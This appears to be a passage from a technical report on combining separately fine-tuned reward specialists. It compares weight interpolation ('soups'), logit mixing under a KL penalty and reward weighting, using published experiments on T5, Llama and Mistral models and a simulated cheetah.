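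Models trained from the same starting parameters can't always be interpolated successfully. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random parameters. The pairs were connected on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, they were connected only when the learning rate was lowered to 0.0003. The smaller steps presumably kept the two runs from drifting apart before they settled.

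Pre-trained language models may have the same problem. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) fine-tuned one base model with several methods and measured the loss on correct answers to school mathematics problems. Two of the tested pairs were connected. The paper reports a sharp barrier, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, in the second half of the line between models trained with RIFT and DPO, two methods that learn from recorded answers. But these losses only rise, which could also mean that the line ends at a worse model. The measure also penalises the DPO model for reasoning at length before it answers, so this is weak evidence of a break.

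### Two identical models with a broken average

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give an example where the cause of failure is easy to see. An attention layer computes how much each token draws on the others. It multiplies one token's representation by a matrix Q to get a query q and another's by a matrix K to get a key k, then uses the product qᵀk as a score. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves the score unchanged, because (−q)ᵀ(−k) = qᵀk.

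Interpolating between the original layer and its reversed copy, with coefficient λ on the copy, gives the query matrix (1 − λ)Q − λQ = (1 − 2λ)Q. The key matrix is scaled by the same factor, so every score is multiplied by (1 − 2λ)². If a token gives scores of 2 and 0 to two others, the original layer converts them into attention of 88% and 12%. At λ = 0.25 the scores fall to a quarter of their size, and the attention becomes 62% and 38%. At λ = 0.5 all scores are zero, so the layer attends equally to both tokens and has lost what it had learned about which tokens matter.

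The two copies give identical answers to every prompt, so any reward would score them equally. Neither conflicting goals nor a difference in skill causes the interpolated model to fail. Averaging the copies' outputs instead of their weights would work perfectly.

Shi and colleagues tested the effect on T5-large, a language model. They trained one copy for relevance and another for factuality, and soups of the two did about as well as mixing their outputs. They then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of the relevance model. Its behaviour stayed the same, but the soups now did noticeably worse than mixing outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning would not flip whole matrices like this, since each would have to pass through zero. The example shows why a common starting point matters, but it is not evidence that specialists trained from one checkpoint often fail this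 way.

### A collapse between nearly identical goals

A more natural failure comes from simulated locomotion. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a simulated cheetah on two objectives, running forward and saving effort. Scripted teacher A weighted them 0.6 and 0.4, and scripted teacher B weighted them 0.4 and 0.6. They trained a reward model on each teacher's preferences and a separate policy on each reward model, starting both policies from the same parameters. They then interpolated all the policies' parameters and scored the results with the teachers' true rewards, averaging over five training seeds.

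Each teacher's return is a known weighted sum of the forward reward F and the effort cost E, so we can solve for F and E from the two returns. At the midpoint (λ = 0.5, where λ is the coefficient on teacher B's policy), 0.6F + 0.4E = 819.6 and 0.4F + 0.6E = 497.8, which gives F = 1,463 and E = −146.

| λ | Return for A | Return for B | Forward reward | Effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 | 4,025 | −208 |
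| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 | 1,815 | −150 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 | 1,463 | −146 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 | 1,597 | −154 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 | 4,189 | −213 |

Adikari and colleagues do not report the returns of the two unmerged policies, so readers cannot check Hypothesis 1 directly. But the midpoint between those policies is also the midpoint between the merged policies at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8. These two merged policies average 2,380 for teacher A and 1,517 for teacher B, about three times the midpoint's returns, so there is a barrier on this line whatever the unmerged policies' returns are. The unmerged policies could satisfy Hypothesis 1 only if they averaged no more than 820 for teacher A, far below some of their own merges.

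The paper's welfare score gives two thirds of the weight to the teacher with the lower return and one third to the other. The returns give a score of about 605 for the midpoint and about 1,841 for the best merged policy, while the policies that LEMUR trained jointly for both teachers reached 4,886. The LEMUR figure takes the best of six policies, and weak specialists may explain some of the gap, but the merged policies are clearly poor compromises.

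Adikari and colleagues describe the teachers as conflicting, but the merged policies show almost no conflict, since both returns rise and fall together across all five. The penalty for effort is small compared with the reward for running, so a faster cheetah scores higher on both returns. A collapse therefore doesn't require conflict. The paper tests LEMUR, but not interpolation, with more opposed teachers, weighted up to 0.9 and 0.1, so it doesn't show whether stronger conflict would make the collapse worse.

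The more likely cause is the lack of pre-training. The two policies shared their initial parameters, but the paper doesn't mention any earlier training. If they started from random values, each had to learn to run after the split, and nothing ensured that corresponding units would play the same role in both. Adikari and colleagues likewise suggest that averaging requires fine-tuned models that lie in a shared, connected region. Rame and colleagues had better results with simulated walking, using a method that starts every specialist from a pre-trained model, so locomotion itself is not the obstacle.

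This is still an inference because the experiment has no control. Merging two policies trained for the same teacher would show whether the difference in goals matters at all. Training one policy to run before copying it would test the effect of pre-training.

### Merging after reinforcement learning

Evidence from language models suggests that reinforcement learning makes models easier to merge, even though LEMUR's policies, which were hard to merge, were also trained that way. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on five tasks, once with supervised examples and once with reinforcement learning. They merged the models in pairs and measured how much of its original score each task lost. They used both plain averaging and TIES, a merging method that drops small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest.

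| Task | Supervised, averaged | Supervised, TIES | Reinforcement, averaged | Reinforcement, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16% | 8.3% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Programming | 7.4% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Following instructions | 23% | 25% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles | 65% | 58% | 56% | 24% |
| Ranking | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| All five | 22% | 19% | 17% | 7.1% |

Three reinforcement-learning algorithms, including the PPO that Rame and colleagues used, gave smaller losses than supervised training. So did reinforcement learning on models with 3 and 24 billion parameters.

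Part of the explanation is how far training moves the parameters. On the three tasks for which Ren and colleagues report it, supervised training changed the parameters by 4.8 to 7.8 units in total, and reinforcement learning by only 0.6 to 0.8. One reason is that reinforcement learning scales each update by how far a response's reward differs from the expected reward. If a model solves a problem half the time, that difference averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once it succeeds 95% of the time, the average is below 0.1, and the updates nearly stop. Supervised training doesn't scale its updates this way. Learning from the model's own responses also helps keep the change small, since supervised training on correct answers the model had written moved the parameters much less than training on a fixed dataset.

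The direction in which merging moves a model also matters, not just the distance. If only distance mattered, an eightfold reduction should have cut the worst-case loss by a factor of 64, but the average loss under plain averaging fell only from 22% to 17%. Ren and colleagues found that moving each model a fixed distance in a random direction did little harm, whether it had been trained by supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Moving the same distance towards the merged model harmed only the supervised models.

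Dilution explains the drop in the puzzle score better than a collapse does. Plain averaging keeps half of each model's change. A method that kept 70% of both changes raised the merged model's score from 37.8 to 60.7, compared with 85.2 before merging. If a barrier had separated the two models, adding more of both changes would have been unlikely to raise the score.

The comparison also favours reinforcement learning for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. The reinforcement learning runs started from a model already trained with supervision on mathematics, programming and instructions, and they used a fifth of the learning rate of the other runs. They therefore shared more training and took smaller steps, both of which help networks stay connected. Performance dropped most on puzzles, perhaps because the shared training did not include them, but it did not include ranking either,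 and performance on ranking dropped little.

The two results are compatible because a short reinforcement-learning run leaves a capable model close to its starting point, while a policy that learns to run from scratch moves further away. But neither experiment merged language models trained on opposed rewards. Ren and colleagues combined separate tasks, where one model can in principle keep every skill.

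### Broken, or working but suboptimal

A soup that falls short of reward weighting may still be a good model. Comparing it with picking a specialist at random helps show whether it is merely suboptimal or has hit a barrier. The soups in the *Bone Soups* example beat the random pick, while the equal soup for the bell-shaped rewards drops below it once the peaks are more than about 1.56 apart. For a suboptimal soup, fine-tuning on blended rewards can reach compromises off the line between the specialists' weights. Avoiding a barrier requires specialists that stay closer together, through more shared training, smaller steps or, as *VC-Soup* proposes, filtered training data.

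When a merged language model fails completely, the failure is obvious from its output. Shi and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on data favouring better answers and one on data favouring safer answers, and then merged them with coefficients outside the usual range. With coefficients of 2 and −1, the merged model still wrote coherent text. With 3 and −2, which goes past the first model by twice the distance between the two, it repeated the word "Start" over and over.

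Within the usual range, their results look quite different for the three conflicting goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They trained a specialist model for each goal from Llama-2-7B, using HH-RLHF prompts. The average scores from choosing a specialist at random can be calculated from the specialists' own scores.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
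| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| Random specialist, equal odds | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Equal soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The equal soup scores higher than the random choice on helpfulness but lower on the other two rewards, so Hypothesis 1 fails. All ten mixtures that Shi and colleagues report violate it, each falling below the weighted average on at least one reward, sometimes by no more than 0.02. Rame and colleagues found no such violations in their own tasks, which were mostly milder.

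Yet none of these soups has collapsed. All ten score slightly beyond the flat triangle that joins the three specialists' scores, so choosing a specialist at random, whatever the probabilities, could not match any of the soups on all three rewards. In most of the mixtures, the helpfulness specialist has more influence than its coefficient suggests. Reward weighting still reached better compromises between harmlessness and humour than the soups, and a loss of connectivity cannot explain that difference.

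## Compromises that the specialists' weights do not contain

A soup can miss a good compromise because the specialists never learned it. Alternatively, the specialists may together contain all the information needed to find it, but averaging their parameters distorts that information. Combining the specialists' probabilities instead of their parameters helps distinguish these cases, because under a KL penalty there is an exact rule for combining the probabilities.

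### The exact optimum under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt, so that a policy is just a list of probabilities π(y), one per response. Training maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

with the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same constant ν for every response:

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = ν.

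Solving for π(y) gives π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z, the tilted form of the initial model given at the start of this report. The objective is concave in the probabilities, so this is the only maximum.

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms gives

R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z,

so anyone who has the initial model and a perfectly trained specialist can recover the specialist's reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the objective shows that any policy π achieves β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). A policy's shortfall is therefore β times its KL divergence from the optimum, and Shi and colleagues use this divergence to measure how good a combined policy is.

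Now take several specialists, all trained with the same β. The user's weighted reward is

Σ μᵢRᵢ(y) = β Σ μᵢ log(πᵢ(y)/π₀(y)) + constant.

Tilting the initial model by this reward gives π₀(y)·Π(πᵢ(y)/π₀(y))^μᵢ, and because the preference weights sum to 1, the initial model cancels:

π_μ(y) ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^μᵢ.

The best policy for any mix of preferences is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives the same derivation for two rewards.

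The logarithm of a weighted geometric mean is a weighted sum of logarithms. A language model's last layer outputs logits, which are scores equal to the log-probabilities of the next token up to a constant. Shi and colleagues therefore run every specialist on the text so far, average the logits with weights μ, pick the highest-scoring token, and repeat. They call this method multi-objective decoding, and it is also known as logit mixing. It needs no access to the rewards and no further training. They also prove that if a response has the highest combined probability, no other response is both more likely under the initial model and at least as good on the weighted reward.

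The derivation requires the user's goal to be a weighted sum of the rewards. The average score of the worst few per cent of responses, where the user chooses the percentage, is not such a sum. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this goal in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained one policy that takes the percentage as an input, and it matched or beat logit mixing on the worst responses.

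### A compromise that both specialists rarely give

Suppose there are three possible responses. A is ideal for the first reward and terrible for the second, B is the reverse, and C is fairly good for both. The initial model gives each a probability of one third, β is 0.1, and the user weights the rewards equally.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Averaged probabilities | Logit mixing |
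|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 99.33% | 2 in a billion | 49.67% | 0.66% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 2 in a billion | 99.33% | 49.67% | 0.66% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 98.67% |

Averaging the specialists' probabilities is the same as the coin toss between them described in earlier sections. It produces C less than 1% of the time and earns about 0.003 on each reward, while logit mixing produces C 98.7% of the time and earns 0.49 on each.

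Both calculations start from the same two specialists, neither of which produces C more than once in about 150 attempts. The results differ because a geometric mean is low whenever either specialist gives a response an extremely low probability, and neither does this to C. The first specialist makes A about 150 times as likely as C, but the second makes C over three million times as likely as A. The second ratio is much larger, so C has a higher geometric mean than A. The specialists therefore already give the compromise a small probability, though they almost never produce it.

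Logit mixing reproduces this result exactly only when each response is a single token. For longer responses, the optimum is a geometric mean over whole responses, but the method mixes one token at a time. Suppose both specialists open with "Yes" or "Well" with equal probability. After "Yes" they agree on the next word, but after "Well" one chooses a certain word 99% of the time and the other chooses a different word 99% of the time. The optimal mixture over whole responses opens with "Yes" 83% of the time, because every continuation of "Well" is unlikely under one of the specialists. Mixing the first token alone gives 50%, because that token's probabilities don't reflect the later disagreement. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may lower performance for this reason. Their algorithm can keep several partial responses at once, which would help, but in the main experiments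 they kept only one.

### When averaging the parameters is exact

For some networks, a soup gives the same result as logit mixing. If the parameters were the logits themselves, averaging the parameters would average the logits, and the soup with λ = μ would be optimal. As Shi and colleagues point out, the same holds if fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer, which multiplies a vector h, computed by the rest of the network, by a matrix W. All specialists then share h, so (Σ λᵢWᵢ)h = Σ λᵢ(Wᵢh), which is again an average of logits.

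The equality breaks when earlier layers change too. Take a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix U and then by W, and let two specialists differ in both matrices. The equal soup's logits are

½(W₁U₁x + W₂U₂x) − ¼(W₁ − W₂)(U₁ − U₂)x.

The first part is what logit mixing would produce. The second is an error that arises only because the two layers multiply each other, and it grows as the specialists' weights move further apart in both layers. Real networks have many more layers with non-linear steps between them, which makes the errors harder to write down, but they arise for the same reason. This interaction between layers also causes much of the curvature in parameter space that bends the best compromises away from the straight line between the specialists.

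Training only the final layer would make a soup exact, but such changes seem too small to produce the range of behaviour that users want. Wang and colleagues trained summarisation models on many preference weights at once and varied which layers responded to those weights. When only the final layer did, the summaries barely changed. For a news story about the Super Bowl, the model wrote "US viewers watched the Super Bowl with a huge audience" whether the preference weights favoured factual consistency or overlap with a human summary. When all the layers responded, the summary changed from a remark about a huge audience to one that gave the figure of 120.8 million viewers. In a larger experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, adjusting only the final layer produced nearly the same trade-off at every setting.

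### A proof that soups can miss the optimum

Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, for the KL penalty and nearly every other penalty of the same general kind, there is some combination of network, rewards and preference weights for which no soup of the optimal specialists is the optimal policy. This contradicts the assumption, which they attribute to work on soups, that every user's best policy is a soup.

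Their example for the KL penalty has three responses and three rewards. Each reward gives 1 to its own response and 0 to the other two. The initial model is uniform and β = 1, so the optimal specialist for each reward has a logit of 1 for that reward's response and 0 for the others, which gives that response a probability of 58%.

The network has three hidden units. One set of weights switches the units on, and a second set connects them to the responses. Specialist i switches on only unit i and connects it to response i with a weight of 1. A soup switches on unit i with strength λᵢ and connects it to response i with weight λᵢ, so the logits are (λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²).

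Consider a user with preference weights (0, 1/3, 2/3). The optimal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or these numbers plus any constant t, since adding a constant to every logit changes nothing. A soup would need

λ₁² = t, λ₂² = t + 1/3, λ₃² = t + 2/3.

Even at t = 0, the coefficients would be 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to 1.39. A larger t only raises the total. Merging coefficients must sum to 1, so no soup is optimal.

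The proof does not show how much the user loses, but we can calculate it from the same numbers. The last column gives the weighted reward minus the KL penalty.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 |
| Soup with λ = μ | 27.2% | 30.4% | 42.4% | 0.365 |
| Best soup, λ ≈ (0, 0.30, 0.70) | 26.8% | 29.4% | 43.8% | 0.366 |
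| Optimum | 23.0% | 32.1% | 44.8% | 0.370 |

The best soup achieves 88% of the available improvement over the initial model. Squaring the coefficients dilutes what each specialist learned, but the response ranking is correct and the loss is 0.004 points.

The example also depends on each specialist using its own hidden unit. If all three used unit 1 and connected it to different responses, they would be the same policies as before, but the soup's logits would be (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃), so the soup with λ = μ would be perfect for every user. Shi and colleagues choose the specialists' parameters by hand rather than training them from a common start. Shared pre-training should make specialists more likely to share a unit than to use separate ones, although nobody has shown that it removes the problem in a large model.

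For penalties other than KL, the paper's example uses a network whose parameters are the logits. Its soups are always geometric means of the specialists, while the optimum under a different penalty is another kind of mean, so the two generally differ. The paper says that the assumption behind soups fails for "almost all" penalties of this family, which refers to the share of penalties, not the share of networks or tasks affected. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for soups, but it gives no reason to think that large losses are typical. Evidence for those has to come from experiments.

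### A compromise that leaves no trace

The KL penalty keeps each specialist near the initial model and also makes its output probabilities reflect how good every response is, including those it rarely gives. Theorem 3 of Shi and colleagues describes what happens when the probabilities lack this information.

Suppose there are four responses and no penalty. Response 1 scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and response 2 scores the reverse. The problem has two versions. In the first, response 3 is the good compromise, scoring 0.5 on both rewards, while response 4 scores 0 on both. In the second, responses 3 and 4 swap scores, so response 4 is the good compromise.

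In both versions, the first specialist always gives response 1 and the second always gives response 2. The initial model is also the same in both, so these policies contain no information about which version applies. Any rule that combines them, however sophisticated, must therefore give the same answer in both versions, but the best answer for a user with equal weights is response 3 in one and response 4 in the other. The best such a rule can do is choose each of these half the time, for an average of 0.25 when the optimum is 0.5.

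A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would make the two versions distinguishable. The first specialist would still give response 1 about 99.3% of the time, but it would give the good compromise 0.67% of the time and the useless response 0.0045%. The ratio between these last two probabilities, about 148, reflects the half-point difference in reward. Logit mixing would then choose the good compromise 98% of the time.

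Theorem 3 generalises the example to any penalty that is not a "barrier". A barrier penalty becomes steeper without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy never rules out a response. The KL penalty is a barrier. Total variation and chi-squared, two other measures of distance between distributions, are not, so a specialist trained with either can rule out a response and retain no information about its reward. Shi and colleagues prove that, for such penalties, every combination rule can fall short by an arbitrarily large amount if the rewards are chosen suitably.

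They apply the result to soups as well as to logit mixing. The proof covers rules that use only the policies' probabilities, whereas a soup depends on parameters, which might preserve some trace of training that the probabilities do not. But there is no reason to expect averaging parameters to turn such a trace into the right response. Wang and colleagues tried a similar case, with three responses scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) and no penalty. Soups failed to find the third response, but a model trained on many preference weights found it. Wang and colleagues also point out that logit mixing fails here because it can only combine the two specialists' behaviours.

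### How accurate the specialists have to be

Real specialists do not reach their optima, so the practical question is how much their errors matter. Theorem 4 of Shi and colleagues gives a bound. Let L be the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for any response, and let C limit how far the specialists, both actual and ideal, have moved from the initial model, measured as KL(π₀ ‖ πᵢ). Then the mixed policy's KL divergence from the optimum is at most

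2·exp(C)·L.

Multiplying this by β converts it to reward points. In the three-response example, C is 7.2, so exp(C) is about 1,400. If the log-probabilities are accurate to within 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 28 points, even though rewards only range from −1 to 1.

The exponential factor is unnecessary. If every log-probability is within L of its ideal value, their weighted average is also within L of its ideal value. Normalising the probabilities adds at most another L, so the divergence cannot exceed 2L. With the same numbers, this guarantees a loss of at most 0.02 points.

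The assumption is hard to meet because L is the largest error over all responses, including those a specialist almost never gives, and training does little to correct errors on those. If each specialist in the three-response example gave C once in a million attempts instead of once in 150, it would still be within 0.0007 points of its optimum on its own penalised reward, and a developer who tested it would notice nothing wrong. But logit mixing would then give C only 1.1% of the time, down from 98.7%.

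This failure happens easily because a specialist that trains on its own responses learns almost nothing about C once it rarely produces C. With β = 0.05, even a perfect specialist would give C only once in about 22,000 attempts, and a training run of ordinary length might never sample it again. The formula for the optimum would still hold, but no real specialist would match the probability it gives for such a rare response.

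Wang and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this problem better, because it assumes only that each specialist's penalised reward is within ε of the best possible. The bound multiplies ε by terms that grow with the largest ratio between the two specialists' probabilities for the same response, and that also grow as the least likely response becomes rarer. In the three-response example, the ratio is about 485 million, so the bound is too large to guarantee anything. It does show that specialists are safe to mix when each still sometimes gives the responses the other gives most often. Strong conflict between the rewards and a weak penalty both reduce that overlap. Logit mixing is therefore least reliable when the goals are opposed, which is also where soups perform poorly, though for a different reason.

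### The experiments of 2024

Shi and colleagues compared logit mixing with soups and, in some tasks, with reward weighting. In every test they set the soups' coefficients λ equal to the preference weights, so part of any gap may come from a poor choice of λ.

On Reddit post summaries scored for quality and faithfulness, logit mixing generally did better than both other methods across eleven preference settings. On the assistant task from the last section, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as goals, logit mixing clearly beat soups on each pair of goals. With all three goals weighted equally, its average reward was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the soup, which is the 12.8% improvement that the paper's abstract reports.

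That percentage is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Shifting the scale could turn the same 0.05-point gap into almost any percentage. A specialist picked at random from the three would average 0.41, better than the soup and only slightly worse than logit mixing. The humour specialist alone would average 0.66, well above both.

Logit mixing is optimal for the reward minus the KL penalty, but the published scores leave out the penalty, so that last figure does not contradict its optimality. The humour specialist may have moved much further from the initial model than the mixed policy did. Shi and colleagues could not check this because their method picks the top token at each step, which leaves no distribution from which to measure the divergence. They instead offer sample responses as a sign that the mixed policy stays reasonably close to the initial model.

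The other preference settings favour logit mixing, with exceptions. The scores are weighted by the user's preferences, in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour.

| Preference weights | Logit mixing | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 |
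| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

Soups win three of the ten comparisons, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. The helpfulness specialist's outsized influence on these soups suits a user who cares mostly about helpfulness. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the soup scores 1.34 for helpfulness and logit mixing scores 0.99. So the soup may win there because it is at a different point on the trade-off, not because its compromises are better.

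Reward weighting did better than logit mixing when the goals were harmlessness and humour. If the theory applied exactly, both methods would produce the same policy, so at least one of its assumptions must fail here. The specialists' probabilities may be inaccurate for responses they rarely give, or mixing token by token may have made the results worse. Reward weighting may also have moved further from the initial model to get its higher scores. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In a test of helpfulness against harmlessness on the BeaverTails data, another method that retrains for each preference also did slightly better than logit mixing.

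Shi and colleagues also tested deliberately undertrained specialists. They tuned three copies of Mistral-7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopped training early, and scored the results out of 100 on five attributes. The specialists averaged between 57.0 and 59.0. The equal soup averaged 57.8, below the mean of the three, while logit mixing averaged 59.5, above the best of them. The differences are small and the test used 200 prompts, but the results suggest that logit mixing does not require perfect specialists when the goals mostly agree.

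Logit mixing doesn't change the models' parameters, so it avoids failures such as the sign reversal in the last section. The models can also differ in size, as long as they share a token vocabulary. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality, which can't be done by interpolating weights. With three quarters of the mixing weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test and produced toxic output 0.6% of the time, compared with 41.7 and 5% for the coding model alone. With equal mixing weights, the programming score dropped to 22.0, lower than that of any of the three models.

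### The cost of running every specialist

Logit mixing needs the same training runs as a soup, one per reward, but it has to run every specialist for each token it generates. Wang and colleagues timed a closely related method, which mixes the logits of a fine-tuned model and its initial model to adjust the strength of the KL penalty. This method took nearly twice as long to generate responses to 1,000 prompts as a single model with averaged parameters. With five rewards, logit mixing would need about five times as much computation per token as a soup.

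Memory is easier to save than computation. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for a soup. Shi and colleagues suggest keeping one copy of the base model and giving each specialist a low-rank adapter. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Swiss-Knife* that memory for full models grows with the number of models times their size, while adapters add only a little for each objective. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has less than 1% as many parameters as the matrix. Adapters don't reduce computation in the same way, because the specialists' internal activations differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so each specialist still needs its own pass through the network.

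Reward weighting requires more training than logit mixing but less compute to generate text. Each of Shi and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs took 18 hours on three graphics cards. Covering eleven preference settings for one pair of goals takes nine runs beyond the two specialists, or 162 more hours, after which each policy needs only the compute of a single model to run. A developer with many users and few preference settings may therefore use less compute overall with reward weighting, while logit mixing suits one who needs many settings for a modest amount of text.

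## The user's preference weights are not the merging coefficients

A soup with λ = μ can serve a user badly either because no soup offers a good compromise or because a good one lies at a different λ. Only the first problem requires new training, so it matters how much of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong λ.

### Multiplying one reward by ten

Rame and colleagues showed that if every reward is a round hill, the best merging coefficients are proportional to μᵢηᵢ, where μᵢ is the user's preference weight for reward i and ηᵢ is the steepness of its hill. With two equally steep hills and equal preference weights, the best soup is the midpoint between the specialists. If a developer then reports the second reward on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its hill becomes ten times as steep but its peak stays where it was, so the specialists and their soups are the same models as before.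 The best coefficients for equal weights, however, become 1/11 and 10/11. To get the midpoint back, the user would have to state weights of 10/11 and 1/11.

Preference weights therefore have no fixed meaning until someone chooses the scales of the rewards. With two rewards there is a natural choice. Let μ be the weight on the second reward and λ the coefficient on the second specialist. As before, Δ₁ is the amount by which the second specialist falls short of the first on the first reward, and Δ₂ is the reverse. On quadratic hills, a soup loses Δ₁λ² on the first reward and Δ₂(1 − λ)² on the second. The weighted loss is smallest at

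λ = μΔ₂ / ((1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂).

In the *Bone Soups* example, Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20, so equal preference weights give λ = 20/28 = 5/7, which matches the longer calculation from curvature. If the developer divides each reward by its Δ, the formula reduces to λ = μ.

With three rewards, rescaling is not enough to make the best merging coefficients match the preference weights. Suppose three specialists lie at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, and their rewards fall off equally steeply. Rescaling each reward so that its own specialist scores 1 and the worst specialist scores 0 makes the middle specialist's reward the steepest, because it had the smallest range. For equal preference weights, the best coefficients are then 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26, rather than one third each.

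The KL penalty makes the best λ less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the parameters were the logits, multiplying a reward by ten would move its specialist ten times as far from the initial model. The soup with λ = μ would still be optimal for the new weighted sum, because the longer step would have the same effect as a larger coefficient. This holds only approximately for real networks.

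### What the shortcut costs

Rame and colleagues tested λ = μ on image captions, with BLEU1 and ROUGE as the rewards. Setting λ this way and choosing it on separate data both came close to optimal across the range of user preferences. The quadratic model suggests why a rough λ can be good enough. An error of 0.2 in λ lowers the user's weighted reward by only 4% (0.2²) of the weighted average of Δ₁ and Δ₂, and both Δs are small when the rewards mostly agree.

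Kong and colleagues found much larger losses on text. They sampled merging coefficients densely, recorded each soup's rewards on each prompt, and then picked the best λ for each prompt as an "oracle". The table compares the oracle's weighted reward with the weighted reward from setting λ = μ.

| Task | Largest gain | Preference weights at that point | Gains when only one reward counts |
|---|---|---|---|
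| BeaverTails questions | 13.1% | Helpfulness 0.4, safety 0.6 | 1.5%, 6.4% |
| Assistant | 19.3% | Helpfulness 0.6, humour 0.4 | 4.8%, 7.8%, 12.4% |
| Summaries | 24.7% | Quality 0.4, faithfulness 0.6 | 4.4%, 9.1%, 19.0% |

The score rose from 0.600 with λ = μ to 0.749 with the oracle, a relative gain of 24.7%. The paper describes this figure as the share of attainable utility that λ = μ leaves unused, but that share is 19.8% of the oracle's score.

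The last column is another reason to discount these gains. When only one reward counts, λ = μ is the specialist for that reward, so there is no trade-off to misjudge. The oracle still gains up to 19%, partly because it picks the highest-scoring of many responses to each prompt. A developer could get a similar benefit by sampling many responses from a single model. The oracle's gain therefore combines the effects of picking the best response, correcting a λ that is wrong overall, and adjusting λ for each prompt. The paper does not report results for the best single λ across all prompts, which would separate the last two effects.

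Its main results give part of the answer. For each soup with λ = μ on BeaverTails, Kong and colleagues report the weighted sum of the two rewards and the largest weighted shortfall from a perfect score. We can calculate each reward from these two numbers if we assume that shortfall is on the reward with the smaller weight. The scale runs from 0 for the worst policy tested to 1 for the best.

| Coefficient on the helpfulness specialist | Helpfulness | Safety |
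|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

(The published figures are averages over three runs, which do not settle the individual rewards at 0.4 and 0.5.)

A user with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety gets a weighted reward of 0.555 from the soup whose merging coefficients match those weights (λ = μ). A soup with a helpfulness coefficient of 0.1 would give them 0.600, or 8% more, while still using the same λ for every prompt. Part of the problem is therefore a wrong overall λ. But the better soup is almost the safety specialist, so this user gains by giving up on a compromise between helpfulness and safety.

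### Safe and risky prompts

The best λ can also differ between prompts when μ stays the same. Kong and colleagues argue that putting more weight on the helpfulness specialist does little damage on a safe prompt, because harmlessness is already largely satisfied, but that a risky prompt needs more weight on the harmlessness specialist.

| Question | Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
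| What do you know about drug testing? | Explanation | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | Refusal | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| When is the best time to break into a house? | Advice | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| | Refusal | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

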